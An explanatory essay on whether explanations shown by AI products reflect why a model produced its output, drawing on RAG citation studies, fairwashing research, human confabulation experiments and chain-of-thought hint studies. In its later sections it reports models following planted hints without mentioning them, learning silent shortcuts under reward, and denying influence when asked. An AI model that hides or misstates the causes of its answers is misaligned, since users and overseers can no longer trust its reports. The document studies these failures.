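# When an Application's Explanation Misstates Why an AI Model Gave Its Answer

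## Explanations written by an application, and what makes one true or false

Many products that use AI show a reason next to the AI's output. A search assistant lists links under its answer, a video app puts a line such as "You commented on similar videos" beside a recommendation, and an insurer's software may add a paragraph on why a claim needs a second look. An application-written explanation is a reason that the product adds to the AI's output by attaching a citation, filling in a template or having a second AI model write something. It often comes from a different part of the product than the output did, so it can be well written and contain only correct facts and still misstate why the output occurred.

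### Models and the products around them

A language model is a computer program that developers train on very large amounts of text. It writes an answer piece by piece, each time predicting the next word or fragment of a word from everything before it. It stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. People don't write these numbers by hand, and they can't learn why the model gave an answer just by reading them.

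Some models write at length before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science for policymakers, calls these models reasoning systems and the intermediate text a chain of thought. Writing out a chain of thought helps a model with hard problems. The text also looks like a record of how the model reached its answer, but it takes experiments to find out whether it is one.

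In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents, such as web pages or a company's own files, and gives them to the model before it answers. The model can draw on both the documents and what its weights retain from training, but it doesn't necessarily use the documents it was given.

The product includes the model and the components around it. In the report's example, OpenAI's GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A system may also contain a filter that blocks some outputs. The EU AI Act makes the same distinction in *Recital 97*, under which a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. The developer decides which component writes the answer, which one picks the links and what wording appears on the screen. The user sees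 one page and usually cannot tell the components apart.

### Which component writes the reason, and from what

A retrieved citation is a link or marker that ties a statement in the output to a document the system found. Products make them in at least two ways. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the answering model write citations in a standard format along with the answer, and software then turns them into quoted text and document positions. Google Cloud's component, described in *Check grounding with RAG*, works on finished text. A developer submits a text and up to 200 reference passages and gets back, within half a second, a score from 0 to 1 for how well the passages support the text, plus citations for the sentences they support. In one sample text, the first sentence says that James Cameron directed *Titanic*, and the second says that Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet starred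 in it. The second is wrong about Pitt, so only the first gets a citation, and the overall score drops to 0.54.

That check is useful, but the component receives only the text and the passages, with no information about how the text was produced. A person could have typed it. The component's citations can therefore show that a passage agrees with a sentence, but not that the sentence came from the passage. In 2024, Google's *Double-check responses from Gemini Apps* warned users that a link was "not necessarily what the Gemini app used to generate its response". The current help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, no longer carries that warning and says more loosely that the links may include content related to parts of the response.

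A templated reason is a sentence written in advance that a rule chooses or fills in. TikTok attaches such reasons to the videos it recommends, and Social Media Today reproduced the company's list: the user's interactions, the accounts they follow or might follow, recent posts from their region, and videos popular there. Social Media Today's writer remarked that these reasons come nowhere near the depth of the ranking system itself. The rule has only the data the developer connected to it, which might include scores from the ranking model or might be just the user's history. If it has only the history, "You commented on similar videos" can be true even if the comment had no effect on the ranking.

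A second-model explanation comes from a model other than the one that produced the output. The developer gives the second model the output, perhaps some of the input, and an instruction to explain. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) discussed an early form of this design, in which a separate "generator" learns from explanations people have written. This training favours text that resembles a human explanation, and Jacovi and Goldberg found no guarantee that the text matches what the first model did.

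Better source material improves these explanations, up to a point. Methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output, and a language model can turn their numbers into sentences. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that those sentences can still omit causal claims, overstate them or include invented ones. A reasoning summary is also an explanation written by the application when a different model shortens the chain of thought, as Anthropic's *extended thinking* documentation described in 2025.

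All of these differ from a self-explanation, which the model that gave the answer writes itself, for instance when a user asks a chatbot why it answered as it did. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that such a request only starts another run of the model, which predicts the words of an explanation without access to the computation behind the first answer. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* similarly warns users that Gemini "can misrepresent how it works", including how it cites sources. Sarkar's argument does not fully support the paper's title, though, because a model without access to its earlier computation may still describe how it usually behaves well enough to be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that self-explanations do help predict what a model will do.

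Sarkar judged citations more generously, counting the web references in Microsoft Copilot as true explanations because they come from a mechanism that is separate from the model and has privileged access to information about how the output arose. Google Cloud's component is also separate, but it lacks that access. Its links help readers check a statement, but coming from a separate component is not enough to make them explanations.

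### Faithful, plausible, correct

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it names what actually caused the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg are the usual source for this distinction. They complained that researchers measured one and reported the other. Their example of the danger was a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also wanted faithfulness graded rather than treated as all-or-nothing, because an explanation simplifies the computation behind an output, and a critic can always find some input on which the two differ.

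In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that demand for user-friendly interfaces leads product designers to favour plausible explanations, which may make them less faithful. They don't measure this effect, but the incentive is easy to believe in, since customers can see at once when an explanation reads badly but not when it is false.

Whether the answer is right is a further matter. Jacovi and Goldberg made this explicit in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), where plausibility means being convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. Suppose that someone asks a RAG assistant in what year a bridge opened. All four combinations can occur (the cases are invented):

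| Answer | Explanation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Faithful | The assistant took the year from the page it cites. |
| Right | Unfaithful | The assistant produced the year from its training, then attached a page that happens to contain it. |
| Wrong | Faithful | The assistant copied a misprint from the page it cites. |
| Wrong | Unfaithful | The assistant produced a wrong year from its training, then attached a page about the bridge. |

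Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, study the case where a model gives the right year but cites a page it didn't get the year from. They call this post-rationalization, meaning that the model writes the answer first and then cites a passage that looks close enough. Such a citation can get a perfect score for citation correctness, which measures only whether the document supports the statement. It still works for a reader who opens the page to check the year. But it misleads anyone who treats it as an account of how the model produced the answer, such as an editor who corrects the page and expects the assistant's answer to change, when it does not.

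An entirely false explanation can improve a user's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that claims to highlight the words that mattered to a model, but actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even though none of the highlights reflect what the model computed. Evidence that an explanation helps users judge the output therefore does not settle whether it accurately describes the model's process, or vice versa.

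### An invented insurance claim

In an invented case, Ms Hale claims £1,900 after a burst pipe ruins her floor. Her insurer's tool scores every claim, pays those with low scores and sends the rest for manual review. Hers goes to review because of her postcode. If she had lived two streets away and everything else had been the same, the tool would have paid her that afternoon.

Her screen shows other reasons. It cites clause 7.2 of her policy, which lets the insurer ask for evidence of a loss, and displays the line "Unusual claim amount". Below that is a polite explanation that the claim's value is hard to confirm because it came without receipts for the flooring.

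Each of these explanations cites a true fact but wrongly presents it as the reason for the decision. Clause 7.2 exists and permits what the screen implies, but a search component found it after the decision, and the scoring model never received the policy. The amount is above average for a burst pipe, but a rule that compares claims with the average filled in the template, and a £900 claim from the same address would also have gone to review. The receipts are missing, but the scoring model has no field for receipts. A second model identified the omission after it was given the claim form and the result and instructed to explain the result to the customer.

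Ms Hale may now spend an evening disputing the wording of a clause that played no part. She may cut her claim to £1,200, giving up £700 that the insurer owes her, or search the attic for receipts, but none of this would change the score. She probably won't ask about her postcode. If a clerk mistyped it, she misses a correction that takes a minute. If the model treats a poor district as a sign of fraud, she never learns that she has grounds for a complaint. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) describes how an unfaithful explanation in legal settings can give the appearance of principled reasoning and hide a biased or arbitrary pattern.

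*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) goes further and argues that to contest a decision, a person must be able to examine the reasoning that produced it and point to where they disagree. On this view, a post-hoc explanation, one produced after the output it explains, is not enough, because a person who disputes it is disputing only an approximation of the model. That seems too strong. LIME and SHAP approximate the model by fitting its behaviour on inputs close to the one at issue, and a post-hoc explanation that named the postcode would have given Ms Hale what she needed. Her problem was that none of the components on the screen had any connection to the score.

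The paragraph about receipts may still help the employee who reviews the claim, since it is fair to ask about missing receipts. Herrewijnen and colleagues hold both that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation and that people should treat a model's explanations as arguments to weigh. These positions are compatible if we consider what the reader is acting on. The reviewer can check the file for receipts, but Ms Hale has no file that would show her why the tool flagged her.

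### What different kinds of evidence can measure

Over-reliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, distinguish its errors of commission, where a person acts on a bad recommendation, from its errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came. The EU AI Act mentions the bias by name, and Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* examines the legal consequences of that choice.

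Measuring whether users over-rely is fairly direct, because the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong. Measuring faithfulness is harder, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and so rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such measurements, notes that their results can differ across tasks and models, and describes validating these measurements as an open problem.

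Theory can establish what an explanation could reflect, given the information its author had. It gives limits and no frequencies.

The frequencies come from experiments on models, which mostly involve changing something and running the model again. For Ms Hale's claim, an experimenter would change the postcode, keep everything else the same and check the decision, then restore the postcode and change the amount. Researchers who work with text delete the words an explanation names and see whether the output changes, or keep only those words and see whether it stays the same. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes a test in which an observer predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question, once with the explanation and once without. A faithful explanation should make the predictions more accurate. Someone who had read "Unusual claim amount" would wrongly predict that a smaller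 claim would be approved.

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that deletion tests suit language models. A model may give the same answer after the deletion because it was relying on its training rather than on the deleted words, or a different answer because a comma is missing. Its answers may also vary between runs on identical input. These problems are reasons to repeat runs and add control deletions more than reasons to abandon the tests. If an answer stays the same after the words cited in its explanation are removed, that counts against the explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge.

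Audits of deployed products examine what people use, but an outside auditor typically sees only inputs, outputs and displayed reasons. With these, the auditor can measure whether citations are correct and can sometimes show that a displayed reason stays the same when the apparent cause changes. Legal records can reveal more about what happened inside a company because courts and regulators can demand documents. However, these records cover only the cases that somebody pursued, so they can establish that a problem occurs but provide little evidence of how often.

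Experiments on users measure whether people notice a false explanation and how it affects their decisions. They cannot measure faithfulness because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations would not need them. So the experimenter has to know beforehand which explanations are false, usually by having planted them.

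## Theory: which explanations can reflect the cause of an output

We can answer some questions about an explanation from a diagram of the system, without running an experiment. If the diagram shows that the component writing the explanation gets no information about how the system produced its answer, that component can name the real cause only by luck. The system's design also limits what users can learn from the explanations alone.

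### Three conditions for a faithful citation

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the system retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. Earlier researchers had mostly tested only citation correctness, which is whether the document supports the statement.

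Their example is a question about the capital of Germany, for which one retrieved page says that Berlin is the capital and another praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model takes its answer from the first page and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model answers from its training and cites the same page because it supports the answer, the citation is correct but post-rationalized, and the user sees the same thing as in the faithful case. If the model cites the nightlife page because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is post-rationalized and wrong.

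The support condition makes this definition narrower than faithfulness in the general sense. If an assistant misreads a page and takes the wrong year from it, a citation to that page identifies the real cause of the error. The citation still fails the definition because the page doesn't support the statement.

Wallat and colleagues also derive two tests from the causal condition. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or draw the same statement from another document or from memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does. The first test is hard to fail, because a model that repeats its answer may have switched to memory, and the output doesn't show whether it did.

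### Where citations enter the pipeline

In the simplest pipeline, generate-then-retrieve, the model answers from its weights alone. A search component then looks for pages that agree with the finished answer, and the product attaches the links. Because the search happens after the model has written the answer, none of the retrieved pages can have caused it.

In retrieve-then-generate, the system searches first and gives the documents to the model, which writes an answer without citations. A second, independent search then finds documents to attach to the answer. The original documents may well have shaped the answer, but the second search has no record of which ones did. Google Cloud's grounding check could attach the documents in either pipeline.

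Wallat and colleagues call both designs unfaithful because the citation does not reflect what happened while the model was writing. The label fits generate-then-retrieve exactly. It also fits the retrieve-then-generate process, but it may not fit every link, since the second search may find the page the model used. That citation would meet all three conditions, but only by coincidence, and the user couldn't tell it from the others.

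A developer can instead have the model write the citations along with the answer, as Anthropic does. The computation that produces a sentence can then also influence which document the model cites for it, but it doesn't have to. The model predicts a citation marker as it predicts any other text, and it is likely to cite a page that shares words with the sentence, whether or not that page influenced the sentence.

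Cohere trained its model Command R+ for RAG. Under Cohere's template, the model predicts which documents are relevant, predicts which ones it should cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with citations. Wallat and colleagues conclude that citations written this way may be faithful but are not guaranteed to be. In their tests, up to 57% of the citations were post-rationalized, though Khan and Bhuyan later criticized the counting method.

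### When the model already knows the answer

Removing a page and asking again can fail to show whether the page caused the answer. If the question is the capital of Germany, the model will answer "Berlin" with or without the page because it learned this in training. Getting the same answer again doesn't show whether the model originally ignored the page, copied from it, or used both the page and its training.

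Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) uses the standard example of two rocks that hit a bottle at the same time, either of which would have shattered it. Taking one rock away doesn't save the bottle, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it. The paper argues that tests based on removal systematically miss such causes in neural networks, where redundancy is common. Developers can remove many connections from a trained network with little loss of performance, which suggests that its parts do overlapping work. Switching off a model's components therefore has the same problem as removing pages.

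The removal test is informative mainly when the answer changes. If removing the page changes the answer more often than the answer changes between ordinary repeat runs, the page mattered. If the answer stays the same, the page wasn't necessary for it. That is all an editor needs to know if they hope to change the answer by deleting the page, but it doesn't show whether the model used the page.

Researchers can also change the page instead of removing it, for instance by replacing "Berlin" with "Bonn". *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally* (2026) tests cited passages in this way and compares the effect with that of a placebo passage. If the model now answers "Bonn", the page can override its training. But a model may treat a page that conflicts with its training differently from one that agrees with it, as the original did. If the model still answers "Berlin", it may have used the original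 page and rejected the altered one as an obvious mistake. Facts that the model cannot have learned in training, such as invented ones, give a clearer result because the page is their only possible source, but users also ask about facts that the model has learned.

### Asking a model for its reasons

Sarkar argues that a self-explanation is just another run of the model. The argument rests on the premise that a true account of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, the weights or the activations (the numbers the model computed on its way to the output). If the model cannot access these when it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect them.

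According to Sarkar, asking for the answer and the explanation together doesn't help. Adding "Explain your answer" to "What is the capital of France?" may improve the answer, but the explanation is still only predicted text. Sarkar calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they are outside the output they seem to explain, and thinks that even the word "rationalization" implies more introspection than the model has.

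The argument depends on its condition, which clearly holds for a second model when, as is usual, that model receives the text of the output and none of the first model's activations. It can infer a cause from that text, perhaps accurately, but it has no other evidence. A model that explains its own answer within the same conversation is in a better position. Most language models reuse stored intermediate results from earlier words as they write each new one, so traces of the first computation are still available.

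Experiments are needed to tell whether a model uses those traces to describe itself accurately. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table for numbers of roughly that size with a separate calculation. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which involves carrying the one.

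### Simplified copies of a model

A developer can give the explaining component more information by fitting a simpler model to the original's decisions, as LIME does. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such explanations "must be wrong". If the simpler model agreed with the original everywhere, nobody would need the original. So when the original is too complicated to understand, the simpler model has to differ from it somewhere. If the simpler model agrees in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and someone who receives a single explanation doesn't know whether it is one of the wrong ones.

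Agreement with a model's predictions doesn't show that an explanation reflects their cause either. Rudin imagines a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the data, so a second model that copies the first could reproduce its predictions fairly well with the rule that people are high-risk because they are black, although the original doesn't use race. Comparing a black and a white person of the same age with the same record would reveal the difference, since only the copy treats them differently. A copy that matched the original on every possible input, including such pairs, would have to depend on the same features, but a copy that matches it only on the people in a database doesn't have to.

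Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, replies that scientists often learn from false models. The ideal gas law assumes that molecules do not attract one another, yet it still teaches students something about gases. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also notes that such deliberate distortions are common in science, and aims to separate them from deceptive explanations.

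This defence is stronger for the gas law because physicists know roughly when the law breaks down and have a more accurate equation for those conditions. A customer reading one sentence on a screen doesn't know when the explanation fails and has no better one to turn to. The defence also covers only explanations derived from the model's behaviour. Ms Hale's "Unusual claim amount" comes from a different calculation, so it isn't a simplified description of the scoring model. Rudin's argument has little force against modest explanations such as "Your postcode changed the result", which describes one decision and can be entirely true without being able to replace the model.

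### One explanation from a remote service

Ms Hale cannot tell from her screen that the stated reason is false. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove that this holds for anyone in her position. They compare the situation to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour and gives them another reason they are likely to accept.

The proof concerns a service that makes one of two decisions about each person and runs where the user can't inspect it. Le Merrer and Trédan divide the data about a person into features that the service's operator can admit to using and features that the operator wants to hide. They call a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) legitimate if changing the hidden features never changes its decision. They also make lying as hard as they can by requiring the service to always give an explanation that fits both the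 user's own data and the decision. The user still can't check whether the same reason would lead to the same decision for everybody else.

The service can still lie. It first uses its real, discriminating classifier to make a decision about a person. Then it invents a legitimate classifier that reaches the same decision, and truthfully explains the invented one. A suitable classifier always exists, because the service could use a rule that rejects exactly this person's combination of admissible features and accepts all others. Half of all legitimate classifiers would work, because each has an opposite that reverses all its decisions, and exactly one of the two agrees with the real decision about this person. A single decision with a single explanation therefore cannot show whether the service used a hidden feature.

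With more queries, a user can look for what Le Merrer and Trédan call an incoherent pair, meaning two people with the same admissible features but different decisions. One such pair proves that a hidden feature mattered, and every discriminating classifier has at least one. Ms Hale's claim would form such a pair with an identical claim from two streets away that the insurer paid at once. The proof depends only on the two decisions, so it would hold even if the insurer had given no reasons.

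A user who fails to find a pair can't conclude that none exists without trying every possible input. To see how long a search might take, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on records of 1,000 German bank customers and swapped sensitive details between profiles. Swapping employment, sex and marital status, age and foreigner status together changed 4.25% of the decisions, while swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. They estimate that to be 99% confident that no pair existed, a tester would need to test 160 pairs for the combined swap and 2,555 for sex and marital status alone. A regulator could run that many tests, but an ordinary customer could not, and the service can block accounts that send too many queries.

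The proof relies on conditions that may not hold for other products. Finding a contradiction requires decisions that exclude each other, such as paying a claim at once and sending it for review. Recommending one video doesn't exclude recommending another, so this method cannot expose a false "You commented on similar videos". The proof also assumes that the same input always gets the same decision. If a language model's answers vary between runs, a difference between two answers may be due to chance. The impossibility result applies to users who can only send queries, not to an investigator who can demand the code.

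### Choosing a convenient explanation

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) defines fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a machine learning model respects some ethical values. It introduces LaundryML, a program that a dishonest provider could use to find short lists of if-then rules to present as the explanation of an unfair model. LaundryML penalizes a list for disagreeing with the model, for treating two groups differently and for being long. Raising the penalty for unequal treatment produces explanations that look fairer but agree with the model less often.

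LaundryML measures unfairness as the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. On US census data, where the model predicted who earned more than $50,000, the model's gap between men and women was 0.13. LaundryML found rules with a gap of 0.058 that agreed with 90.8% of the model's predictions. On Florida criminal records, the gap between racial groups was 0.17 for the model and 0.080 for the rules, but the rules agreed with only 74.8% of the model's predictions. An auditor with access to both the model and the rules would notice that they disagreed on about a quarter of the cases.

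Someone who asks only about their own case can't make that comparison. Aïvodji and colleagues also used LaundryML to explain individual predictions to 2,634 women whom the census model had placed in the lower income group. With a heavy penalty on unfairness, it found rules for each woman that gave the same result as the model and showed no gap among similar people.

The 2019 experiments suggested that detection might be possible, since the rules fitted new cases slightly worse than the cases LaundryML had tuned them to. But Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) that such explanations can carry over to people outside the original group, and that the attack can transfer from one model to another. They expect detection to be difficult in practice.

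Fairwashing can use true statements. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group and tells a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan with twice the income. That may be true, but the bank leaves out that they would also have got it as a member of the favoured group. A product that picks the most presentable reason from a list leaves the applicant just as badly informed, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

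### Justifying a decision without describing it

The strongest reply to this is that a reason can be worth having even if it doesn't name the cause. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of an appeals court, which examines whether a trial judge's written reasons are sound. The court does not investigate whether a judge who used to be a prosecutor was inclined to side with the police anyway. The judge may not know either, since people are often unaware of their own motives.

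Babic and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In their main example, a patient is low on the waiting list for a kidney. They argue that the hospital owes this patient a moral case for the ranking, based on factors such as need and the chance of a successful transplant. An approximation of the model's arithmetic, they say, would not provide one. They hold that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

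This does little to help most application-written explanations. Babic and colleagues themselves criticize LIME and SHAP for purporting to give motivating reasons but failing to do so, and they doubt that software should write justifications at all. A line headed "Why you're seeing this" also implies that it gives motivating reasons.

Their argument is convincing where the reader can check the justification. An appeals court can check a judge's reasons against the trial record and the law. Sarkar gives the example of a user who asks an AI system for a spreadsheet formula. The user needs to know what the formula does, and can try it on a few cells, but hardly needs to know how the model came up with it.

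An explanation that gives a good reason but not the actual cause fails when the reader acts on it. Fleisher argues that a bank that tells an applicant their income was too low respects the applicant's right to an explanation only if income actually drove the decision. Low income may be a good ground for refusing a loan, but if the model based its decision on something else, an applicant who takes a second job and reapplies may be refused again.

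Barez and colleagues would require this of every justification, excluding any assertion that can be reversed without changing the conclusion. That rule is too strict because a decision can be overdetermined. If a bank has two good grounds for refusing an applicant, each sufficient alone, the rule would prevent it from stating either, although the applicant needs to hear both.

The comparison with courts also has an exception that Babic and colleagues acknowledge. If the trial judge took a bribe, that matters on appeal however sound the written reasons are. Similarly, a fair question about missing receipts doesn't excuse an insurer that picked out the claim because of the customer's race. Babic and colleagues would look for such hidden discrimination in the pattern of outcomes, which can reveal it without any account of how the model works. But that takes records of many people's claims, and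 Ms Hale has only her own.

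## Experiments on rationalization in people and in language models

People often don't know why they did something, but they can nearly always give a reason. To show that a reason is false, an experimenter has to know the real cause, which is easiest if the experimenter introduced it. Psychologists ran such experiments on people decades before AI researchers ran them on language models.

### Reasons people give for their own choices

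*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by were asked which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

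In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later answered quick questions, such as naming a detergent. Some pairs were meant to prompt particular answers. Students who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, the prompting raised the share of target answers from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Nearly all could still recall the word pairs, but almost none mentioned them.

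Participants also reported influences that didn't exist. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some students got a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description had no detectable effect on how much the passage moved readers, yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it made the passage more moving.

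Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their choices by judging which causes would be plausible, rather than by recalling the actual cause. If so, an outsider should explain a choice about as accurately as the person who made it. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a long file on a woman applying for a job at a crisis centre. They varied five details, including whether she was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and said how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect such ratings.

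The results are correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none:

| Rating | Participants' reports and observers' guesses | Participants' reports and true effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were very accurate about what had affected their ratings of her intelligence, but so were the observers, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the true effects. Everybody knows that good grades make a person seem intelligent. For the other three ratings, the participants and observers agreed with each other, but both groups were wrong. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

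The experimenters acknowledged several weaknesses. The planted cause may have been one of several, so a person who named a different cause may have correctly identified a more important one. Some people may have denied that position affected them because the idea sounded silly. The experimenters also asked their questions afterwards, so the results don't show how well people could do if someone alerted them beforehand and trained them to pay attention.

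Critics later objected that some of the statistical tests were inappropriate, and a reanalysis of the job-applicant experiment found that participants had some access to their reasons. The correlations in the table are also less reliable than they look, since each compares group averages for only five details. Other psychologists continued to defend verbal reports as data, including what people say aloud while working on a problem. The evidence therefore supports the claim that people asked about a choice sometimes give a plausible cause instead of the real one, but not the broader claims in the most pessimistic passages of the 1977 article.

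### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Experiments like these compare groups. If 20% of students say "Tide" after learning the word pair and 10% say it without learning the pair, the pair probably prompted about half of the "Tide" answers in the first group, but nobody can tell which ones. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving a false reason.

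They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. Each participant saw 15 pairs, and for three of them the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) as they happened. Including every later suspicion raised the figure to at most 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked very different. Of the people who missed every swap, 84% thought they would notice such a trick.

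Most then explained the choice they hadn't made. Some reasons could only have come from the photograph in the person's hand, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman said they had liked her dark hair. Others fitted only the original choice, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn. Raters who didn't know which explanations were for swapped photographs found that they didn't differ from the rest in confidence, detail or emotion.

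The same group found similar results in other settings. In three preliminary experiments with abstract patterns and faces on computer screens, participants detected 19% to 37% of the swaps. In a later experiment with samples of jam and tea, people detected no more than a third, even though some of the swaps exchanged cinnamon-apple for bitter grapefruit. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented the method as a way to revive Nisbett and Wilson's line of research, which people cited constantly but no longer pursued.

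The experiment shows that a sincere, detailed and confident reason can be false, and that a listener may be unable to tell it from a true one. It does not prove that people invent their reasons when nobody has tampered with the choice. Johansson and colleagues also had no doubt that most people would spot the swaps if they were told to look for them.

### Planting a hint in a question

With a language model, an experimenter can ask the same question with and without the planted cause, which is hard to do with a person who remembers the first time. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual procedure, which has four steps:

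1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, for instance B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to C.
4. Count how many chains of thought in those cases mention the hint.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, switches to the hinted answer in 200 of them, and mentions the professor in 50 of those 200, a rate of 25%. The other 800 cases are excluded because the hint didn't change the answer, so an explanation that omits the hint doesn't omit any cause the experiment identified.

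A model's answers can also change by chance between runs, and a chance switch to C would look as if the model had used the hint and concealed it. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem with questions that the model gets right without the hint, hints that point to wrong answers, and open-ended questions. A model is unlikely to give a particular wrong answer by chance when it isn't choosing from four options.

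The method goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's group reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct choice was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position for a new question, even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The chains of thought contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers but no mention of the pattern. The stocking experiment had found much the same in people, whose choices were also influenced by position.

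Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in 2025, using six kinds of hint. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) puts the figure for the same experiment well under 20%, probably because the rates differed widely between kinds of hint.

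Chen's group also tested whether more training would help. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

Rewarding correct answers can teach a model to use a shortcut without mentioning it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes training a model on arithmetic questions with hints, 75% of which were correct, so a model could get about 75% of the answers right by following the hints without doing any arithmetic. As training went on, the model followed wrong hints more and more often, but its chain of thought seldom mentioned them. Four alternative training methods substantially increased how often the hints were mentioned, so the omission depends at least partly on how developers train models.

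### Hints that changed nothing

*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a hint experiment with 9,154 tests on 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. All the hints pointed to wrong answers. When told only to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. Rates ranged from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B, which completed far fewer trials than the others.

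The overall figure resembles Chen's but measures something else, because Mehta counted all trials, including those where the model ignored the hint. In one of these, the question was what GDP stands for, and a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Gross Domestic Product" and didn't mention the tag. The tag didn't cause the answer, so omitting it didn't make the explanation less faithful, though Mehta treats the omission as an example of the problem.

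Mehta's counts of outcomes give a better idea of how often the model followed a wrong hint without mentioning it. It did so in 382 (10%) of the 3,819 trials in the main experiment where the instructions didn't ask it to report hints.

Mehta also asked each model afterwards whether it had noticed a hint and whether the hint had influenced it. In 99.4% of the ordinary trials, the model said it had noticed the hint. This does not prove that the model omitted the hint deliberately, as Mehta claims, because the question was still in the conversation and the model could have found the hint by rereading it, even if it had missed it the first time. The follow-up answers were also poor evidence of whether the hint had influenced the model. Mehta records a denial in 317 of the 382 silent cases. The models were presumably denying that the hint had influenced them, since they almost always confirmed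 seeing it.

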